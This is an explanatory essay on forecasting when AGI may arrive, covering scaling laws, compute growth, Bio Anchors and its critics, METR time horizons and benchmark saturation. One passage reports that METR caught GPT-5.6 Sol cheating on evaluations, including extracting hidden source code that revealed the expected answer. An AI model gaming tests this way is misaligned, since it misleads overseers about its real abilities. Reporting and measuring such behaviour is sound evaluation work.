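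Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, called data "the fossil fuel of AI" in 2024. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, replied that he was wrong to treat the supply of good data as finite, since companies pay people to make more. It put the annual revenue of three firms that supply such data, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, at over $1 billion each. This only partly answers Sutskever, because people can't write hundreds of trillions of tokens to order. The firms mostly sell expert answers and practice problems, which companies use in later stages of training, so the pre-training laws don't predict how much a model would gain from another billion dollars' worth.

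### Whether low loss amounts to intelligence

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that scaling up language models will not produce human-level intelligence. In his view, people and animals learn most of what they know about the world by watching it and acting in it, and a system that predicts text doesn't acquire the same understanding. If he is right, scaling laws could accurately predict how a language model's loss falls as it is scaled up, even though scaling would not lead to AGI.

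A power law shows that a model is learning its task at a predictable rate, whatever the task is. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained small neural networks on random walks through a graph of 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. The models had to predict the next point in each walk. All they could learn was which points were linked, but their loss still followed power laws in model size and in data, much as it does for language.

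The usual reply is that predicting text is especially demanding. As Ord notes, Alan Turing saw that almost any intellectual challenge can be posed in writing. To predict the last line of a proof, a model has to do something like follow the proof. Kaplan and colleagues also found that models trained only on the Reddit-linked pages got steadily better at predicting books and encyclopaedia articles, so the gains weren't limited to one source. This makes it plausible that very low loss on all human writing would require a great deal of intelligence. But the loss doesn't show how much of each improvement comes from following proofs and how much from knowing more names and turns of phrase. A model also learns only from what people have written down, while some of the work AGI would have to do depends on knowledge nobody has put into words.

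### Pre-training at the largest scales

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord wrote that pre-training scaling had "stalled". That could mean either that loss was no longer falling as the scaling law predicts, or that it was but the gains no longer justified the expense. OpenAI used about ten times as much pre-training compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, and many users found the improvement modest. Kaplan's formula predicts an 11% fall in loss for that increase, compared with 19% for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a modest improvement is about what the law would lead us to expect. The leading companies seldom publish the loss of their largest models, so outsiders can't tell for certain which happened.

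Companies still use the method. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a framework for choosing pre-training methods by how well they scale. Meta reported in April 2026 that changes to its pre-training had made its Muse Spark model much more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison.

### Scaling reinforcement learning

Most of the excitement since 2024 has been about reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct ones. Researchers measure the share of problems it solves, which can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

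*P* = *S* + (*T* − *S*) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*k*)

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve relating the share of problems a model solves to the compute used in reinforcement learning. The curve depends on the share solved at the start, the ceiling, the compute at which the model is halfway to the ceiling, and the steepness of the climb. Using smaller runs, they successfully predicted the results of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip used for training). The ceiling differed from one training method to another, so a curve fitted to one method gives no limit for reinforcement learning as a whole.

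Game scores behave similarly. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for runs up to 100 times larger in two game environments. Chess-style ratings were much easier to predict than average scores, which may help explain why Thompson's chess curve worked so well.

Predictions are less reliable outside the field in which a model trained. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model mainly on maths problems, fitted curves to its scores, and then continued training until it had used almost twice the compute. The maths scores followed the predictions well, but the coding and planning scores often didn't. Training on the same maths problems also moved two models' performance in opposite directions on many other kinds of task. This matters for AGI, which needs ability in most fields.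 Meta reported more encouraging results, with smooth gains on tasks that Muse Spark had not seen in training, but this is a company's account of its own product, and the unseen tasks may still be similar to the training tasks.

Ord estimated that matching the step between one GPT generation and the next through RL takes about a million times the RL compute. The estimate starts from two graphs OpenAI had published of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on a competition maths exam, one for RL compute and one for inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. With 100 times the inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by RL alone takes 10,000 times the compute, or twice as many orders of magnitude as inference needs. Others had estimated that 1,000 times the inference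 is worth about 100 times the pre-training, which is roughly one GPT generation. Doubling those three orders of magnitude of inference gives six for RL.

Scaling up RL was cheap at first because companies spent so little on it. If RL accounts for 1% of the cost of training, using ten times as much RL raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, as it apparently did for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, using ten times as much RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord therefore expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before RL scaling stopped being cheap.

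Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises treating Ord's 10,000-fold figure with caution. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also make the curve steeper. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, an improved method more than doubled the slope. Both points are fair, but a curve twice as steep would still need 100 times the compute for the same gain. Meta and Microsoft also both describe their own RL gains as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Their reports support Ord's general picture but don't settle how steep the line is. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed suggests that the growing compute needs of RL have not stopped progress, though it doesn't show whether RL, pre-training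 or new ideas are responsible.

### Paying for longer thinking

Ord thinks RL mainly taught models to use much longer reasoning, which leaves inference as the form of compute that companies can still scale. o1 used about 30 times as many tokens per answer as the model it was built on. A company pays for training once but pays for inference every time somebody asks a question. Ord also argues that longer reasoning gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. Others give RL more credit because, as Ord acknowledges, reasoning models beat their predecessors at maths and science even with the long reasoning turned off.

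Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls, by its rough estimate, five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on a hard maths benchmark. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch warns, however, that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small, cheap models behind much of the decline.

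Price matters more for some forecasts than for others. A system that did most cognitive work well but at enormous expense would count as AGI but not as HLMI. Epoch gives the example of an AI that can build the web interface for a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. If a programmer would do it for $3,000, the AI would become cheaper than the programmer in one to two years at the rates of price decline Epoch reports.

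## Whether compute trends can date AGI

To get a date for AGI from computing power, a forecaster needs to know how fast training compute is growing and how much AGI will need. Researchers can measure the growth but can only guess the amount needed. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy combined the two in a 2020 forecast known as Bio Anchors, and enough time has passed to check its projection of compute growth.

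### What researchers measure

The main public record is Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year earlier. These figures are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. All of these estimates are uncertain, some much more than others.

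- **Training compute.** Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold a year. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies compute by about 1,000 and the higher one by almost 8,000.
- **Price.** Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of chips, so the yearly rate depends on which years one picks. John Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, worked with a range of 35% to 60% a year.
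- **Algorithmic progress.** Epoch's estimate is about threefold a year. This is the least certain of the three, because researchers can only infer it. Crox warns that some gains may not carry over to the next generation of models, in which case multiplying them by compute overstates progress.

Public data on training runs may also be getting sparser. In July 2026 the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still xAI's Grok 4, from a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run should have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 by then. Either no company had trained a model that large, or one had and outsiders couldn't estimate its size. Only the first would mean that growth had slowed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten models would be above 10^26 operations by 2026, but that is hard to check when developers keep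 their figures secret.

Epoch now also estimates the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). These estimates help show how much compute a company could use for a training run, but not how much it did use.

### The trend that predicted a stall

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold a year. At least a few people extrapolated this to a single run costing about $1 trillion by 2025. Since nobody could pay that, they expected compute growth to stop and then funding and interest in AI to collapse (an "AI winter") unless AGI came first.

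They were right that nobody could pay a trillion dollars, but the trend they extrapolated was wrong. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* noted in 2022 that OpenAI's estimate was too aggressive, and that there was evidence the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. Later estimates put the doubling time at roughly six to ten months. Over the seven years to 2025, doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied compute by about 27 million, while doubling every six to ten months multiplies it by 340 to 16,000. Epoch estimated that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, cost about $400 million.

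So a measured trend can mislead forecasters in either direction. Those who expected a stall used the newest figure from a leading company, as people who expect AGI soon often do today.

### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra asked when a developer would be able to afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most people who discuss the forecast treat such a model as AGI, though it does not quite fit the definition used here. Cotra circulated the forecast as a draft and, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, called the numbers "very much in flux".

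She first estimated how much training such a model would take with 2020 algorithms. She used the human brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computing had gone into producing a brain. She considered four kinds of answer, one of them in three versions, for six "anchors" in all.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
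| Lifetime | as much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | a brain-sized network that practises tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | the same, for tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | the same, for tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | a brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
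| Evolution | all the computing animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all of these are too low.

The neural network anchors get most of the weight. They depend on the length of the tasks the model has to practise, because a million attempts at an hour-long task take far more compute than a million attempts at a one-second task. But a long task may break down into short ones. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a model that learns to write a good next sentence and then writes a whole essay by repeating this. He says the part of the analysis that technical reviewers disputed most was whether the hardest work can be split up in the same way.

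Cotra then projected how much compute a developer could afford. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

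The third step was to estimate when the required compute would become affordable. Karnofsky says that at 2021 prices, training a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks would have cost something like a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Falling prices and growing budgets would eventually make it affordable. Epoch's summary gives about an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

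### Scoring the growth rates

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, compares Cotra's forecast with actual trends. It relies on Crox's comparison, which uses Epoch's data. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, which was impressive in 2020, but she did not account for training runs getting longer. Her worst error was on algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year but was actually about 200%. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

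GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, and the middle of Cotra's range is about 10^35, so the gap was about twelve orders of magnitude. The number of years needed to close it at a steady rate is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

- At 3.6-fold a year, 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years, which leads to about 2042.
- At 10.7-fold a year, 12 ÷ 1.029 = 11.7 years, which leads to about 2032.

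About three quarters of the difference between the two rates comes from algorithmic progress. The 2042 date is earlier than Cotra's median because she expected growth to slow after 2025, whereas this calculation holds it constant. The 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute is also uncertain, because it includes 3.6-fold growth in training compute, which is below the bottom of Epoch's interval. With Epoch's central figure of fivefold, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year and closes the gap in 2030.

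Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought progress would be harder on a transformative task than on a simple benchmark that many researchers were working on directly. According to Alexander, later research found that progress is instead much faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements.

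She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. But even using the study's rate unchanged, the same calculation would have given about 2038, so most of the error came from using image classifiers as a guide to language models.

A commenter on Alexander's post suspected that social pressure had settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that if algorithmic progress had come out higher, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little room to do so, since the study she used was the only suitable one at the time. The commenter answered that in 2022 Cotra had shortened her timeline, to a 35% chance by 2036 and 50% by 2040, through about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed the changes largely to further thought and conversation, not to events. They show that the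 model could have produced quite different dates in 2020 with equally reasonable inputs, though not that she was biased.

### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Tom Davidson published a successor to Bio Anchors in 2023. His model lets AI speed up its own development, and it relates effective compute to the share of human work that AI could do. He estimated that going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he forecast that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years.

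According to Crox, the original model gave a date of about 2040 for AI that could do all economic tasks. Crox then made two changes.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date for full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | late 2034 |
| AI of 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

After allowing for slower growth and a range of scenarios, he arrived at an average of 2030.

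Alexander says that putting Epoch's numbers into the model gives AGI in 2030, but those growth measurements alone move the date only to late 2034, about half of the revision. The other half comes from a new assumption, the 2.5% threshold, which Crox admits is "hard to ground empirically". This assumption lowers the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, a factor of 5,000. Crox thinks anything from 1% to 10% is reasonable, and says 0.25% or 15% would shift the predictions substantially.

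Still, Crox's way of setting the threshold is better than Cotra's. He starts from what current systems can do, so he can revise the threshold as they improve. Nematodes do most of the computing in Cotra's evolution anchor, and we wouldn't learn more about AGI by counting them more accurately.

### The compute that AGI needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, attacked the whole approach in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue that begins with Hans Moravec's forecast from the 1980s. He argued that the date of AGI depends on the available computing power, the state of knowledge about intelligence and algorithms, and the amount of computing needed at each level of knowledge, and that being wrong about any one of these is enough to ruin the forecast. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but the second is much harder to quantify, and he wrote that "we know almost nothing"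 about the third.

He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he sees Bio Anchors as a tool for informing a forecast, and that the failure of earlier biological estimates does little to undermine it. Alexander defends it by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out, so the date barely changes if one removes them and keeps only a brain-sized model trained on tasks lasting hours or days.

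A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong rejected this defence. Rough estimates work when each guess is off by about a factor of two, because some guesses are too high and others too low. Five such guesses multiplied together would typically be off by a factor of less than five. But averaging guesses doesn't help if the method of guessing has no connection to the facts. If an economist averaged the Second Coming and an alien landing into a forecast and got ordinary growth, the forecast wouldn't be credible just because the two cancelled out.

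The reply is right that agreement among the anchors is poor evidence. Their medians differ by a factor of 10^13, so the average depends heavily on the weights, which are Cotra's opinions. Her spending forecast later succeeded, but that tested a different part of the calculation. Alexander also counts the corrected date's fit with current opinion in the model's favour, but current opinion is another forecast, and many of the people who hold it reason from the same compute trends.

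Growth at the recent pace does make the guess matter less. At 3.6-fold a year, compute reaches the lifetime anchor in 2029 and the evolution anchor in 2052, 23 years apart. At 10.7-fold a year, it reaches them in 2025 and 2037, 12 years apart. The year 2025 has passed without AGI, which counts a little against the lifetime anchor, but Cotra gave that anchor a weight of only 5%.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model's conclusion followed mostly from the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any computation eventually becomes affordable, even a simulation of evolution. Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AGI now looks likely to come before Moore's law runs out. The more important criticism turned out to be Nostalgebraist's passing complaint that the estimate of algorithmic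 progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

Yudkowsky had also predicted that new methods would make the calculation irrelevant, which Alexander thinks hasn't happened. Alexander sees only one break in the trends since 2020, in 2024, when companies began letting models reason at length before answering, and he considers it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. The LessWrong reply calls this the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant, since it changed how performance grows with compute. Another reader objected that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training. This argument can't be settled without a rule for how large a change has to be to count as a new paradigm, and nobody has one. But Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting AGI before the 2050s was that either current methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or researchers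 would find better ones, and the first possibility looks fairly good now.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for treating important inputs as single values instead of ranges that change over time. This made the model's forecasts overconfident. The model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

### How long compute can keep growing

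Whichever requirement a forecaster chooses, the date also depends on how long companies can sustain the growth in compute. Crox lists the limits roughly in the order he expects them to matter: energy, at about 10^29 operations for a single training run; money, chip production and data, at around 10^30; and the speed of communication within data centres, at about 10^31. If compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a run would reach 10^29 operations in late 2028 and 10^30 in early 2030.

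The length of training runs may limit compute growth sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and there are economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. On the current trend, leading developers would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute would slow to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster.

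The supply of chips limits how fast they can do that. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the total has grown by taking a larger share of it. They can't do this indefinitely. Their share may be much larger within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. After that, their growth would depend more directly on total production. Companies already spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so speeding up production would take dramatic changes in the economy.

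The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Meta expects to have one equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be about 2.5 times as much in a little over a year, the same pace at which chip sales are growing. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so outsiders can already see much of the capacity that will be available in 2028.

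The table shows when effective compute would reach Cotra's middle estimate and her estimate for long tasks if it grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| After 2028 | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date for 10^35 | Date for 10^37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10.7-fold | 2032 | 2034 |
| Training compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 7.5-fold | 2032 | 2035 |
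| Training budgets stop growing | 4.5-fold | 2034 | 2037 |
| Budgets stop growing and algorithms improve only 30% a year | 1.9-fold | 2041 | 2048 |

A slowdown in chips alone hardly changes the date, because algorithmic progress continues and most of the distance to 10^35 is covered by 2028. The date changes a lot only if algorithmic progress slows too. It could, since the supply of good researchers may not keep growing as it has, and outsiders know less about algorithmic progress than about either of the other trends. In that case, a hundredfold error in the guess about how much compute AGI needs shifts the date by seven years instead of two. Neither column covers the possibility that AGI needs something that more compute can't provide.

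## Whether benchmark curves measure distance to AGI

Forecasters who extrapolate benchmark curves don't have to guess how much compute AGI needs, because benchmarks measure what models can already do. The date they get still depends on what score they assume would indicate AGI, and on whether the test covers enough of the abilities AGI requires. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than most scores because it is measured in hours of human work.

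### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark all of them. METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Each model then tries every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

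A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance of success on every such task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

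In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated its values. The table gives those values up to Claude Opus 4.5, followed by two later measurements.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
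| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | too wide to be useful |

METR's January estimates put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. They differ mainly because progress sped up, so a later starting point gives a shorter doubling time. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. On the old task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and GPT-5's time horizon was about a third shorter than on the new one.

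In March, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, so the true doubling times are probably a little longer than the January figures. METR also warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, because the best models could now do most of the tasks. Only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. That is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Since May, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

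When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR didn't consider its estimate of the model's time horizon robust because the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating attempts.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results on a new set of tasks, some much longer and more open-ended, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

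### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose the horizon was exactly 16 hours in mid-March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long and therefore 3.4 doublings away. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 7 doublings away. Multiplying by METR's doubling times gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
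| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

The dates run from January 2027 to December 2029, although every row starts from the same measurement. The dates depend on the assumptions that the 16-hour figure is right, that the doubling time stays constant, that a 50% success rate is good enough, and that AGI arrives when the horizon reaches a month or a year. The starting point alone could be badly wrong, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month.

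The November figures provide a partial check on the table. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon when OpenAI launched it in early September, and horizons double every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month around April 2027 and a working year around May 2028. Both dates fall between those in the table's first two rows. But METR measured Astra on different tasks, so the agreement may be partly luck.

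The AI Futures Project starts from the same kind of extrapolation. Daniel Kokotajlo now requires a horizon of one working year for an automated coder. The group then allows for each doubling to take less time than the one before, reasoning that somebody who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. If the first doubling took 131 days and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would reach a working year in January 2028 instead of September, and would become infinite by October 2029. METR found that ordinary exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve with shrinking doubling times, but a gradual acceleration would have been hard to detect that early. The AI Futures Project also models AI speeding up AI research, which is why its November forecast moved so much in response to METR's report on Anthropic.

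### What the hours leave out

METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate people's jobs. The people it timed knew no more about each task than a new hire would, while most professionals know their projects well and work faster. The tasks cover only a few fields, and each is clearly defined and self-contained, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that a computer can't score. Models performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

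Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR drew its human testers from a very small and biased sample, and that few of the tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of limited resources. These are good reasons to distrust the number of hours but weaker reasons to distrust the trend, because the same unrealistic tasks, timed with the same people, would distort every model's horizon in roughly the same way. Ord similarly argues in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that such a clear trend suggests METR is measuring something real. He also notes that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can mark, which are the only kind in the test.

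The gap between fields may matter most for AGI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in other kinds of work, including self-driving and general computer use, grew at similar rates but differed widely in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If models have a 40-hour horizon in software and a 24-minute horizon, a hundred times shorter, in another field, that field is about two and a half years behind at 131 days per doubling. AGI has to do most cognitive work, so its date depends on the fields that lag.

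Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. On METR's older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A logistic curve through those two points puts the 95% horizon at about two minutes and the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. The last figure is surely too low, because a few broken tasks can drag down that end of the curve, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same at higher success rates.

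METR's November tests included tasks that called for judgment and had no answer key. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR specialises in designing evaluations, so its staff may have set a high standard, but they were also well placed to recognise a useful evaluation.

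Naam compares the benchmark with data on everyday work inside Google and OpenAI. He finds that models handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

His comparison shows that the benchmark greatly overstates what models do reliably at work, but not that real progress is slow at every success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November report, found that between March and October its agents' success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so their horizon had more than doubled in seven months. Fitting logistic curves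 to these figures gives a doubling time of three to five months, about the same as METR's. The fitted horizon for October is a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's new tasks. At 131 days per doubling, the agents' horizon on everyday research at OpenAI would be roughly a year and a half behind the benchmark.

This calculation is rough because it uses only four percentages. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That could exaggerate the trend if they chose easier tasks, or hide some of it if they chose harder ones.

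### Epoch's index and the missing scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader than METR's set of tasks. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, using a method similar to chess ratings. Each model has an ability score and each benchmark has a difficulty score, and the gap between the two determines the model's expected result on that benchmark. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167.

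Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index rose at 16.4 points a year from August 2025. To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch fitted several curves to each of four measures and checked which best predicted held-back data. Three of the four, including the index and METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

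Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 130 days at 14 points a year and every 111 days at 16.4 points, almost exactly matching METR's 131 days and 3.6 months (about 110 days). The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the two measures are not independent. Both consist largely of tests with clear right answers, and companies train their models on similar problems.

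Neither measure shows how far away AGI is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that to tell whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, we need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI ability, so a score can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's scale for this problem by recalculating the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, and that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although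 both are tenfold increases.

This weakens the 89-day doubling time, because the best models crossed the easy stretch during 2024. Growth since then is more reliable evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days. So progress stayed fast on the harder stretch, though two models with wide intervals can't establish the rate precisely.

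### Tests that models outgrow

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small game-like environments with no instructions. It measures how efficiently a player works out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best model scored under 1%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

That score came from a software setup with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model remembers. Astra scored 62.7% on the neutral setup that the foundation uses to compare companies, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the moment AGI arrived. The foundation called Astra the best model it had ever tested, but said that saturating the benchmark doesn't prove AGI, because the benchmark's closed, predictable puzzles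 leave out the complexity of the real world.

ARC-AGI-3 was designed to be hard for the models of its day, and such tests track general ability poorly. Suppose a teacher gives a pupil a hundred questions and uses the ten she got wrong as next year's exam. If she gets eight of them right next year, her score on those ten rises from 0% to 80%, even though her score on the full hundred may have risen only from 90% to 98%. Benchmark designers who select problems that current models fail produce the same effect, so their curves rise faster than overall ability does.

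These tests can still disprove claims that models can't do a particular thing. A claim in March that language models could not learn the rules of an unfamiliar game would have been wrong by September. But once models score near the maximum on a test, critics and test designers move on to another weakness.

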